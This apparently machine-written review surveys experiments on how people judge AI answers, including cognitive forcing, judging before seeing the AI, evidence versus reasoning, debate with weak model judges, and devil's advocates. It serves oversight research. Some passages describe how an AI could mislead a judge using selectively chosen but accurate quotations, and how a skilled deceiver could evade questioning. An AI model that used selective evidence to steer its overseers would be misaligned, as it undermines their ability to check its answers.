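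## Judging first and showing evidence instead of arguments

A well-written paragraph can also persuade a judge to abandon a correct answer, which is why some people think counter-arguments are the wrong remedy. An AI that can out-argue professional canvassers will probably sound convincing about the oral house sale whether it defends the "no" or attacks it. A second argument gives the non-expert more persuasion to resist, and it may not help them choose if both cases are equally fluent.

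People may also read arguments without checking them. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that people rarely analyse each explanation an AI gives. Instead they form a general impression of the system's competence, which the mere presence of an explanation can improve. If so, a fluent explanation can lead people to accept a bad answer, and a fluent objection could lead them to reject a sound one for the same reason.

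Critics of counter-arguments would rather change what the judge sees. Some would withhold the AI's answer until the judge has answered alone. If the two then agree, their agreement is some evidence that the answer is right, because the AI could not have influenced the judge. Others would show the judge sources and quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict. The judge can look up a passage from a statute, and its wording doesn't depend on how persuasive the AI is.

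### Withholding the answer

Buçinca and colleagues tested *cognitive forcing*, which means interrupting people at the moment of decision so that they think before accepting a suggestion. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient:

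| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy where the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. The averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about 5 points where the AI was right, so the gain was nearly 4 times the loss. With this AI, the gain had to be 3 times the loss to break even, which is why overall accuracy hardly changed.

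The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. People also tended to do better against wrong suggestions when they liked and trusted the system less, which could make it hard to get people to use an effective design.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing techniques failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) found that people made better decisions with a system that gave advice only when it was likely to help than with one that gave advice constantly.

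In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) compared judging before seeing the AI's assessment with judging after seeing it. They modelled their task on RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see RisCanvi's assessment first and then confirm or change it. These officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend.

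In the experiments, people judged defendants' guilt from witness statements and saw an assessment attributed to an AI either before or after giving their own. Wrong assessments reduced accuracy, particularly when people saw them before judging. According to *Judge first, then ask*, a guide for people who use AI at work, people who judged first were nearly twice as likely to be right when the AI was wrong as those who saw its assessment first. When the AI was right, those who saw its assessment first did better.

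People can hold firmly to a first answer. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants decided whether patients needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery, and many answered before the AI's recommendation appeared. When the recommendation was wrong, participants abandoned a correct first answer in only two of 31 cases. In another 26 cases, they had already made the same mistake as the AI, so answering first did not protect them.

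### More time with the answer on the screen

A milder remedy is to show the AI's answer and give the judge longer to think about it. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a class, using facts such as their absences and past failures. They told participants that the AI was 85% accurate. In 8 of the 36 test questions, they reversed the AI's correct prediction, making it wrong. People disagreed with these wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds per question and 67% of the time when they had 25. Rastogi and colleagues concluded that extra time reduces anchoring.

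Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects that disagreement with the AI doesn't measure anchoring. People with more time may have disagreed more because they moved further from an anchor, or because they deferred to the AI unless they saw a clear reason not to and had longer to find one. The researchers had given them good reason to defer by telling them the AI was highly accurate and choosing practice questions that confirmed it. Someone who is right 62% of the time alone, and whose errors are independent of the AI's, should expect an 85% accurate AI to be right in about 78% of their disagreements. But the predictions people saw in the test were only 58% accurate. Participants were mistaken to follow them, but they had been misinformed rather than biased.

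A second experiment, with 479 people, supports Collins's doubts about time as a remedy. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, including the one with no AI. One group got 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. When a low-confidence prediction was wrong, this group answered correctly 37.5% of the time, about the same as people whose time did not depend on the AI's confidence. Accuracy on these questions rose to 43.8% in a group that had the same time limits but also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high, so they knew which predictions to doubt. That was still well below the 61.8% scored by people with no AI.

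### Combining independent answers

Collins argues that people more often rely on AI too little than too much, and asking them to answer first could make this worse. Berger and colleagues found people reluctant to accept correct advice in ten datasets. In at least two of these, on deepfake videos and predictions of rearrest, people had answered before they saw the advice.

The tie-break procedure avoids this reluctance by taking the disagreement to a second person, who hasn't seen either answer. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people changed their own minds. But the second person rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people defending their own correct answers.

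The procedure was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and more accurate than advice with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons. But Berger and colleagues calculated these results by recombining answers that 1,229 people had already given, so nobody has yet shown that the gains would occur in a working organisation. A second person was necessary in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

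All three comparisons in which the procedure did worse than explained advice came from the fake hotel reviews, where people alone were barely better than chance. The reason is clear from the arithmetic. If each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the procedure's accuracy is

hp + h²(1 − p) + h(1 − h)p

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The others cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. In the running example, with h = 0.55 and p = 0.75, the procedure gives the right answer 67% of the time. Recchia and colleagues' participants did better than that by talking to the AI, and copying it would have scored 75%. If both people are right 85% of the time on their own, the procedure scores 91%. With this AI, people need to be right more than about 63% of the time on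 their own for the procedure to beat copying it.

The main reply to those who would withhold the AI's answer is that a judge who knows nothing about land contracts can write down "yes" or "no" before seeing it, but that judgment will be close to a guess. *Judge first, then ask* concedes that answering first does nothing for someone who cannot form a view, but also says that the weakest performers gain most from it, because the tie-break procedure helped them by about 8 points and the strongest by about 2. Those gains depended on the second person. The gain was 17 points when Berger and colleagues paired a weak performer with a strong one, but pairing two weak performers gave a result about a point worse than ordinary advice.

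A weaker judge may still help if they know when they are guessing. The Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior describes a test in which language models predicted neuroscience results better than human experts. Combining a person's predictions with the models' still improved accuracy, but only when the method used confidence ratings.

### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind combined human and AI ratings based on confidence, then tested what an AI should show the people who check the doubtful cases. They took 1,918 sentences from replies that Google's chatbot had given to real users. People recruited online rated whether each sentence was accurate. An AI fact-checker also rated each sentence, after splitting it into claims, searching the web, selecting word-for-word quotations and reasoning about each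 claim. The researchers sampled its output 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by how often the valid outputs agreed.

The AI was right 87.7% of the time, individual raters 75.1%, and a majority vote of the raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences.

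They then gave new groups of raters different parts of the AI's report. Bridgers, in a talk called *Scalable Oversight*, says such presentations can be more or less "leading". The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences. The figure of about 45% follows from the other two in its row.

| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
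| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The reasoning and verdicts helped people when they were right and hurt them about as much when they were wrong. Adding a confidence score did not prevent this, and people also followed the AI's mistakes when shown just the overall verdict with a confidence score. The quotations helped people when the AI was right and did not significantly affect them when it was wrong. This is the best evidence for showing sources instead of arguments.

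Whether an AI should hide its reasoning depends on how often it is right. Compared with the full report, quotations alone gained about 19 points where the AI was wrong and lost about 7 where it was right, a ratio of 2.8. At that ratio, quotations alone are better only if the AI is right less than about 74% of the time. That was true of these doubtful sentences, but the AI was right far more often on the others. Jain and colleagues found that, where the AI was more confident, some fuller reports worked better than quotations.

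The advantage of quotations over no assistance is also statistically fragile, with a p-value of .023 in an experiment that compared nine kinds of assistance with none. A further group of raters with quotations raised the combined accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%, but many of them may have practised in earlier rounds. When the researchers later tested practised raters, the combination reached 90.3% without assistance, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Practice may therefore explain some of the two-point gain. Reports that included the AI's verdicts and confidence now made the practised raters less accurate.

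One group saw two full reports that argued for opposite verdicts. Jain and colleagues call this debate, but neither side replied to the other, so it was closer to double consultancy. These raters scored 64.9%, significantly worse than raters with quotations but not significantly worse than those with no assistance. The two reports didn't mislead them when the AI was wrong or help them when it was right. The raters may have ignored the reports, which contained twice as much text as the next longest version. The result supports the complaint that more argument can be a burden. It is weaker evidence against debate with replies, especially because the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides.

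### Explanations and sources together

Explanations sometimes help people reject an AI's wrong answers. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people had an AI's suggested solution while they looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, and fewer still with full explanations. *AI Watchdog* cites five earlier studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A path is easy to check by adding up its segments, but a non-expert has no similarly easy way to check whether a general rule about land contracts has an exception.

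In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to check. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, the AI's stated certainty and two documents that participants could open. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. Participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

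| | Used correct verdicts | Used incorrect verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference. Participants in all three groups were fairly good at telling correct verdicts from incorrect ones. If "do more research" counts as a rejection, d′ is about 1.0, compared with 0.6 in the running example. Warren and colleagues credit the documents for this. Participants said they had used them in 68% of their decisions, more often than any other source of information. But everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them. The claims may just have been easier to judge than questions about contract law.

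Explanations seemed to replace some of the reading. Among people with no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. This supports the critics' worry, although the people who read less were not significantly worse at deciding which verdicts to use.

### Who chooses the evidence?

An AI can mislead a judge using only accurate quotations. For the house sale, it might show three real decisions in which courts refused to enforce oral contracts for land, none involving a buyer who had paid and moved in. A judge who has never heard of the exception for such buyers can't tell that anything is missing. An expert might notice the omission, but is less likely to need the AI's help.

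Jain and colleagues' results strengthen this objection. Raters who saw only the search results scored 68.7%, barely better than those with no assistance. The benefit appeared when the AI also picked out the relevant quotations, which is the step a biased system would distort. The researchers had trained their system to look for evidence that supported or contradicted each claim. A system biased toward its own answer could select only the supporting evidence.

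Evidence can also persuade people for poor reasons. When Warren and colleagues hid the sources of their documents, some participants treated the presence of statistics as a sign of reliability. An AI's persuasive advantage also seems to come largely from supplying more information, so removing the arguments would not remove all of that advantage.

Defenders of debate can therefore agree that judges should see more quotations and less rhetoric, but still want an opponent to choose some of them. As in the reading-comprehension debates, the opponent could quote what the first AI left out, such as a case where the buyer had already moved in.

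## Effects when the AI is right and when it is wrong

A quotation about buyers who had already moved in would help the judge reject the AI's mistaken "no" in the rebuilt kitchen case, but it might also lead the judge to reject the correct "no" in the handshake case. An average across all questions can hide both effects, so the most useful experiments report results separately for questions the AI got right and questions it got wrong.

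In most of these experiments, a challenge led people to accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers and also fewer of its right ones. The relative size of the two changes helps to show whether people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones or just accepted fewer answers. Comparing that relative size with the break-even ratio shows whether the technique raised overall accuracy.

### Reading both cases before questioning the AI

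The results given earlier for Recchia and colleagues' 192 participants combined two groups. Half read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it, and half did not. The researchers encouraged the first group to use the arguments as a starting point for their questions. The researchers hoped that seeing both cases would weaken confirmation bias, as considering the opposite had done for Lord and colleagues' participants.

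Everyone stated how probable they thought each answer was, before and after the conversation. Recchia and colleagues measured the change in log-odds, where

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

so that a probability of 50% counts as 0. People who had not read the arguments moved an average of 1.60 toward the answer the model gave when asked directly. People who had read them moved 1.07. For someone who began undecided, these are shifts from 50% to about 83% and to about 74%, so the arguments clearly weakened the pull of the AI's answer.

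It is less clear that the arguments made people more accurate. People who read both arguments got 73% of their final answers right, compared with 69% for those who read neither, and the overall benefit was not significant. Copying the model would have scored 75%, and only the group without arguments did significantly worse than that.

On the questions where the model was wrong, however, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate (p < .001). This was an exploratory finding. Recchia and colleagues show the two groups' scores only in a chart, but their other results limit what the scores can be. Across both groups, 72 of the 192 participants got their one question of this kind right. With about 96 people in each group, an ordinary comparison of two proportions reaches p < .001 only if the groups are at least about 23 points apart. The overall scores then imply the rest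 of this table:

| | Model wrong | Model right | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | about 26% or lower | about 83% or higher | 69% |
| Arguments for both answers | about 49% or higher | about 81% or lower | 73% |

On this estimate, the arguments gained at least 23 points where the model was wrong. If they gained exactly 23, they lost about 2 points where it was right, so the gain was about 10 times the loss. A loss that small could easily be due to chance, and Recchia and colleagues report finding no trade-off. A larger gain would imply a larger loss, because the overall difference is only 4 points.

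If the arguments had only made people more suspicious, then by the signal detection formula, as their acceptance of wrong answers fell from 74% to 51%, their acceptance of right answers would have fallen from 83% to about 64%. Overall accuracy would have dropped from 69% to about 60%. It was actually 73%, which suggests that the arguments, or the questions they prompted, helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

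A more direct test gives this less support. Recchia and colleagues predicted that the arguments would widen the gap between how far people moved toward the model's right answers and how far they moved toward its wrong ones. They found no significant widening (p = .48), but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large improvement.

The arguments also made people's stated probabilities less accurate. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.376 for people who had read them and 0.329 for those who had not. (The scale is probably different from the one Rahman and colleagues used, on which both groups would have scored better by always answering 50%. That is unlikely for people who were right 71% of the time.) Recchia and colleagues explain that the group without arguments had more confidence in the model, and that this improved their scores because the model was usually right. With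 a less reliable model, the same confidence would have made their scores worse.

Recchia and colleagues also read the conversations behind the 72 successes. In 40 of them, participants had got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. This method works only if the model is inconsistent when it is wrong, and the researchers warn that it would probably fail against a skilled deceiver or a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent with each other. Telling half of the participants about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

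In a later version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues call this a preliminary experiment and say that its failure to show an overall benefit led them to try a different technique. That is a fair reading of the planned tests, but the result on wrong answers is large enough to justify a replication designed to measure it.

### What a second argument costs

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found a clearer trade-off. Weak language models judged stronger ones in open consultancy, where the stronger model argues for the answer it chose, and in open debate, where it also faces an opponent. When the stronger model had chosen the wrong answer, the judges were much more accurate with open debate. When it had chosen the right one, they were less accurate with open debate, presumably because the opponent sometimes persuaded them of the wrong answer.

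Overall, open debate had no advantage over open consultancy. On questions whose answers were in a passage of text, the judges were more accurate with consultancy. On questions without a passage and questions involving images, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either, and weaker judges were less accurate with debate. A tie means that debate's gain on wrong answers was about at the break-even ratio for that AI, and a worse result means that the gain was below it.

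Kenton and colleagues suggest that the most important thing in training may be for a weak judge to notice when the stronger model is wrong. If so, open debate could be worth using even if it doesn't improve overall accuracy. But a judge who rejects many right answers also trains the model badly, so the argument holds only if missed errors do more damage than false alarms. The trade-off may not be permanent, since debate beat open consultancy in most of Elasky and colleagues' later pairings.

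Showing people a second argument can also make them less accurate when the AI is right. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si and colleagues had people judge whether statements were true. Some saw a language model's explanation for one verdict, some saw explanations for and against, and some saw only retrieved text. When the one-sided explanation was right, people who saw it scored 87%, compared with 73% for people who saw both sides. When it was wrong, people who saw both sides scored 56%, higher than those who saw only the one-sided explanation.

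Explanations for both sides lowered scores by 14 points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they could have raised scores by at most 56 points, even if everyone who saw one-sided explanations had scored zero. That gain is four times the loss, so the two would cancel out with an AI that is right 80% of the time. At these rates, one-sided explanations would produce better overall results with any AI more accurate than that, however badly they misled people when they were wrong.

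Si and colleagues point out that someone who sees one explanation can simply accept the AI's answer, whereas someone who sees two has to decide which is correct, and a language model can write a convincing explanation for a false statement. Judges who see two explanations also no longer have a useful clue, the AI's own answer. This may be why the second argument did so much more harm here than it seems to have done to Recchia and colleagues' participants, who could still ask the model for its answer.

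Seeing explanations for and against also helped people no more than seeing retrieved text. On the statements where the one-sided explanation was wrong, people who saw only the text scored 54%, about the same as those who saw both explanations. Jain and colleagues' raters likewise did not gain significantly from two full reports arguing for opposite verdicts. Both results support the critics who would rather show judges evidence than another argument.

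### Second opinions without reasons

A judge can also learn that somebody disagrees with the AI without hearing why. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested this in three preregistered experiments. Participants decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with advice from an AI that classified 15 of them correctly.

The first experiment had 428 participants, some of whom also saw the verdict of another online worker who had judged the reviews without seeing the AI's answers. From a pool of 34 such workers, the researchers picked three who agreed with the AI on about 77% of the reviews, three who agreed on about half, and three who agreed on about 30%. Each of these participants saw second opinions from only one trio.

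Second opinions from the workers who agreed most often reduced overreliance by 12 points and increased underreliance by 6. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, the reduction would have to be three times the increase to keep overall accuracy from falling, and it was only twice the increase. The figures imply that accuracy fell by about 1.6 points, though Lu and colleagues found no significant change. At the same rates, second opinions would leave accuracy unchanged if the AI were right about 66% of the time.

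The researchers also estimated how much a disagreement on a particular review changed the log-odds that a participant would follow the AI. When the second opinion came from a worker who usually agreed with the AI, disagreement lowered the log-odds by 1.21 if the AI was right and 1.14 if it was wrong. For workers who agreed about half the time, the reductions were 0.98 and 0.96. People seem to have treated a disagreement as a reason to doubt the AI, without being able to tell whether the AI or the worker was mistaken, so they accepted the AI's answers less often whether it was right or wrong.

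The effect was larger for the AI's wrong answers (1.37) than for its right ones (0.93) only with the most contrary workers. But those workers' disagreements were a poor guide to the AI's errors. The AI was wrong on only 25% of the reviews, so someone who disagreed with it on 70% must have objected to right answers in at least 45 of every 70 disagreements.

Participants were no more willing to follow the AI when the worker agreed with it, although they should have been. They therefore used the worker's second opinion as a warning about the AI's answer but not as confirmation of it.

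The participants may not have been thinking very hard. The 20 reviews were 280 to 300 words each, nearly 6,000 words in total, yet half of the participants finished the whole experiment within 176 seconds, so most can only have skimmed the text. People who read it might have been better at deciding who was right. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how hurried judges use a bare verdict than of how careful ones do.

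The second experiment, with 516 people, used the same second opinions, but some participants were told that they came from another AI model. The label made no significant difference. In two of the four groups that saw second opinions, overall accuracy was significantly lower than among people who saw only the first AI's answer.

In the third experiment, participants saw a second opinion only if they clicked a button, and most never did. In one group, the second opinions came from workers who usually agreed with the AI, and 31 people asked for one at least once. Lu and colleagues matched each of them with a similar person who had no such option. Those who asked followed 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61% for the matched people. Their underreliance was not significantly higher, and their overall accuracy of 73% did not differ significantly from the matched people's 69%.

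If these figures are right, people who asked for help were better at telling right AI answers from wrong ones. They asked slightly more often when the AI was wrong (51%) than when it was right (47%), which suggests that they had some sense of when they needed a second opinion. But the evidence is weak, because only 31 people chose to ask, and matching them with people who didn't on things like age and education can't remove every difference between the groups. Underreliance still rose in the whole group that had the option, which includes those who never used it.

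### Objecting to the judge's answer

All the techniques so far add something to the AI's answer or argue against it. An AI can also withhold its answer and criticise the judge's. This avoids anchoring, but it changes which mistakes the criticism can catch.

In *Beyond Recommender*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had 140 people sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Each person made a first choice, then got help from an AI in one of three roles. As a recommender, the AI named a category and highlighted the words for and against it. As an analyser, it highlighted words for and against every category and marked the two most likely categories without choosing between them. As a devil's advocate, it highlighted only words against the person's first choice and suggested another category to consider, even when its own prediction matched that choice.

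Half of the participants had an AI that was right on 90% of the items, and the other half had one that was right on 65%. The researchers told each group how accurate its AI was. People's own accuracy on these items was about 80%.

With the more accurate AI, people made the best final choices when it gave recommendations, and did significantly worse when it acted as an analyser or a devil's advocate. With the less accurate AI, they did best with the analyser, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the devil's advocate. The devil's advocate reduced overreliance compared with the analyser when the AI was more accurate, and compared with the recommender when it was less accurate. But it also increased underreliance.

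The roles changed places because the break-even ratio is 9 for the 90% AI and only 1.9 for the 65% AI. Ma and colleagues' devil's advocate was also at a disadvantage because people's first choices were right about four times in five, so about four in five of its objections attacked a correct choice. It would have attacked correct answers even more often if it had challenged the 90% AI, and less often if it had challenged the 65% AI.

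People were also reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate, however accurate the AI was. These comparisons are based on little data, with just over 20 people in each version of the experiment. The more accurate AI was wrong on only two of the 20 items, so the results on its mistakes depend heavily on which two items those were.

In a larger and more recent experiment, the AI criticised people's reasons as well as their conclusions. Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 402 people whether houses in Ames, Iowa, had sold for a low, medium or high price. In the version with criticism, participants chose a price band, stated their confidence and picked the facts they had relied on. The AI then checked how its own confidence in their choice would change if it added or removed a fact.

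Suppose someone predicts a medium price for a house because of its number of bedrooms, and ignores the quality of the kitchen. If the AI's calculations show that the kitchen matters, the AI asks how much the person's confidence would change if they considered it. After they answer, it shows how much its own confidence would change and what happened with similar houses in its training data. It then covers facts that may be unreliable and evidence for a different price. The person can revise their prediction after each stage but never sees the AI's own prediction.

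Tian and colleagues compared this with an ordinary recommendation and explanation. In both groups, the AI was right about 80% of the houses.

| | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Failed to follow it when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 67.0% | 20.2% |
| Criticism of the person's reasoning | 54.3% | 28.1% |

Both differences were significant. The gain was 12.7 points and the loss 7.9, so the gain was 1.6 times the loss. With an AI this accurate, it had to be 4 times the loss to keep overall accuracy the same. The gain in accuracy was also at most 12.7 points, because with three price bands a person can avoid the AI's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one. The figures imply that the criticism lowered overall accuracy by at least 3.8 points compared with the recommendation. Tian and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, but of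 the two groups, only people with the recommendation did significantly better than people with no AI.

Nearly all of this change was a fall in how readily people adopted the AI's view. In a rough calculation from the averages in the table, d′, which measures how well people knew when to adopt it, rises only from 0.39 to 0.47, while c, which measures general reluctance, rises from −0.64 to −0.34. People never saw the AI's view directly, so "following" it here meant reaching the same conclusion without being told it, which is harder than agreeing with a stated one.

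The technique significantly reduced overreliance among people who knew something about the housing market, those who were very familiar with AI and those with a degree, but not among the rest. The researchers examined many subgroups, so some of these differences could be chance. The result for housing market knowledge makes sense, though, because the technique, like consider-the-opposite, relies on what people already know. It also required significantly more mental effort than the recommendation.

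### Objecting to the AI's answer in a group

The best way to test whether the target of an objection matters is to compare devil's advocates that object to different things. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison. Its 350 participants formed 120 groups, mostly of three, and predicted whether eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each defendant, participants first made a prediction alone. The group then saw the prediction of an AI called RiskComp, discussed the case in a chat, and decided by majority.

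Most groups also had a devil's advocate, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. It opposed RiskComp's prediction in some groups and the majority's first opinion in others. Each type had a static and an interactive version. The static version posted three short criticisms at the start and posted nothing more. The interactive version checked every message and replied with a challenge only if the message argued for the position the advocate opposed.

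Only groups with the interactive advocate that argued against RiskComp were significantly more accurate than groups with no advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (p = .047), which is at most about 7 percentage points. Neither advocate that argued against the majority had a significant effect.

The result is encouraging but fragile, because one p-value just below .05 is not very surprising when four kinds of advocate are compared. Splitting the decisions by whether RiskComp was right doesn't explain where the gain came from. None of the advocates significantly reduced reliance on RiskComp's wrong predictions. The static advocate against RiskComp may have increased reliance on its correct predictions (p = .062), perhaps because weak objections make a prediction look stronger. Chiang and colleagues report standardised scores instead of percentages for these comparisons, so a gain-to-loss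 ratio can't be calculated.

The conditions favoured a devil's advocate that attacks every prediction, because RiskComp was right on only about 56% of the cases from which the researchers drew the groups' tasks. At that rate, the advocate would break even if the gain when RiskComp was wrong were 1.3 times the loss when it was right.

The researchers deliberately weakened RiskComp by training it without any Black defendants who had few earlier offences, and it was right about only 37.5% of such defendants in the experiment. Groups most needed an objection when judging these defendants, but the improvement occurred mainly on the others. One static advocate did ask the right question, "Is the RiskComp model biased against Black defendants?" The group had no good way to find out, because the practice cases had included no Black defendants with few earlier offences, and the advocate didn't know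 what was missing from the training data either.

Groups with the successful advocate also held the longest discussions, and their members rated their own performance lowest. They rated their teammates' contributions as significantly less precise and less useful than members of groups without an advocate did. In Schweiger and colleagues' studies of managers, too, people who made better decisions were less pleased with how they had made them.

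### The techniques compared

Where the results allow a calculation, the ratio of gain to loss ranges from 1.6, for criticism of people's own reasoning, to perhaps 10, for the arguments that Recchia and colleagues' participants read before questioning the model. Even 10 is below the 19 needed with an AI that is right 95% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer did ten times as much damage as rejecting a right one, the ratio needed would be 1.9. A second opinion on every answer would then be just worthwhile, but criticism of people's reasoning would not be.

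The most promising results came from people who could interact with the challenge. Recchia and colleagues' participants could question the model about both arguments, the successful advocate in the group chats replied to what people said, and some of Lu and colleagues' participants chose when to ask. All three results are statistically weak, and the experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. A fixed objection that people could only read or ignore did less to help them tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones.

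None of these experiments simply told people to think of reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. The closest interventions were Tian and colleagues' questions about people's own reasoning and Buçinca and colleagues' cognitive forcing. The evidence for consider-the-opposite still comes mainly from experiments on anchoring and overconfidence.

The table gives changes in percentage points compared with an AI's answer or explanation alone, unless noted otherwise. The net effect is the change in overall accuracy with the AI used in each experiment.

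| Technique | Who supplies the counter-case | Effect when the AI is wrong | Effect when the AI is right | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for both answers, then questions (Recchia and colleagues) | The same AI | Gain of at least 23 (estimate) | Loss of about 2 or more (estimate) | Gain of 4, not significant |
| Open debate with model judges (Kenton and colleagues) | An opposing AI | Large gain | Loss | None or negative |
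| Explanations for and against (Si and colleagues) | The same AI | Gain | Loss of 14 | Negative if the AI is right more than 80% of the time |
| Second opinion on every answer (Lu and colleagues) | Another person | Gain of 12 | Loss of 6 | Loss of about 1.6, not significant |
| Second opinion on request (Lu and colleagues) | Another person | Gain of 14 | No significant change | Gain of 4, not significant |
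| Criticism of the judge's reasoning (Tian and colleagues) | An AI that hides its own answer | Gain of at most 13 | Loss of 8 | Loss of about 4 or more, not significant |
| Devil's advocate against the judge's choice (Ma and colleagues) | An AI that hides its own answer | Less overreliance | More underreliance | Worse than a recommendation from a 90% accurate AI, and worse than neutral analysis from a 65% accurate one |
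| Interactive devil's advocate against the AI, in groups (Chiang and colleagues) | A language model | No significant change | No significant change | Gain of at most 7, barely significant |
| Cognitive forcing (Buçinca and colleagues) | Nobody, unless the judge thinks of one | Gain of 19 | Loss of about 5 | Gain of about 1 |

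## How the gains change with difficulty

The experiments in this comparison used questions of very different difficulty. Most people can tell whether a film review is positive, but few know when an oral contract is enforceable. Some of the differences in results between the techniques may therefore be due to the questions.

A question can be difficult in at least three ways. It may be hard to think of reasons against an answer. The question may take a lot of work to answer, or be so loosely defined that people disagree about what would answer it. Or the AI may know so much more than the judge that the judge can't tell whether an objection to its answer is sound.

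These difficulties often occur together, but not always. A large maze takes a long time to solve, yet anyone can see that a path drawn through a wall is wrong. The question about the house sale takes a minute to read, but a non-expert could think about it all day without discovering the exception for buyers who have moved in.

### When reasons against an answer are hard to find

Listing ten reasons against an answer can raise less doubt than listing two. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) reports two experiments on *hindsight bias*, the tendency to believe, once an outcome is known, that one would have predicted it. Participants listed either two or ten thoughts about how an event might have turned out otherwise. Those who listed two showed no significant hindsight bias. Those who had to list ten found the task difficult, and their hindsight bias increased.

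This probably happens because people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who struggles to think of a tenth way the event could have gone differently concludes, even after listing ten, that there weren't many such ways, and the actual outcome starts to seem inevitable.

An experiment in *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* produced the same backfire without a long list, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that the ninth and tenth thoughts are weak and make the whole list less convincing. Among people considering other outcomes, those who contracted their brow muscles, as people do when concentrating, rated the known outcome as more likely than those who did not. People who frowned or listed many thoughts while considering the known outcome instead rated it as less likely. If the same holds for AI answers, a judge who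 has to find ten reasons *for* an answer might end up doubting it.

In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, researchers asked people to imagine other results for a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election, and to write down either 4 or 12 thoughts. Having to produce 12 backfired by increasing hindsight bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. Their bias tended to fall.

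A non-expert judge could easily make the mistake that those people avoided. If asked for ten reasons why the buyer might be able to enforce the oral sale, the judge would probably run out after one or two. The judge could then think the AI's "no" is secure, when the list is short because the judge has never studied law.

For someone who knows the subject, though, difficulty in finding objections is evidence that an answer is right. The car experts thought of an average of 1.33 reasons against the more plausible of the owner's two prices and 2.67 against the less plausible one. Suppose an expert can find a serious objection to 80% of an AI's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, and the AI is right 75% of the time. The probability that the AI is right rises to 92% if the expert finds no serious objection and falls to 43% if the expert finds one. If a novice finds objections to 20% of answers,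 whether they are right or wrong, the probability stays at 75% with either result.

An expert who looks for opposing reasons and finds none can therefore reasonably become more confident, but a novice who does so is making a mistake. Asking for only one or two reasons, as the researchers did with the public managers, reduces the risk of a backfire, but it doesn't help the novice find good reasons.

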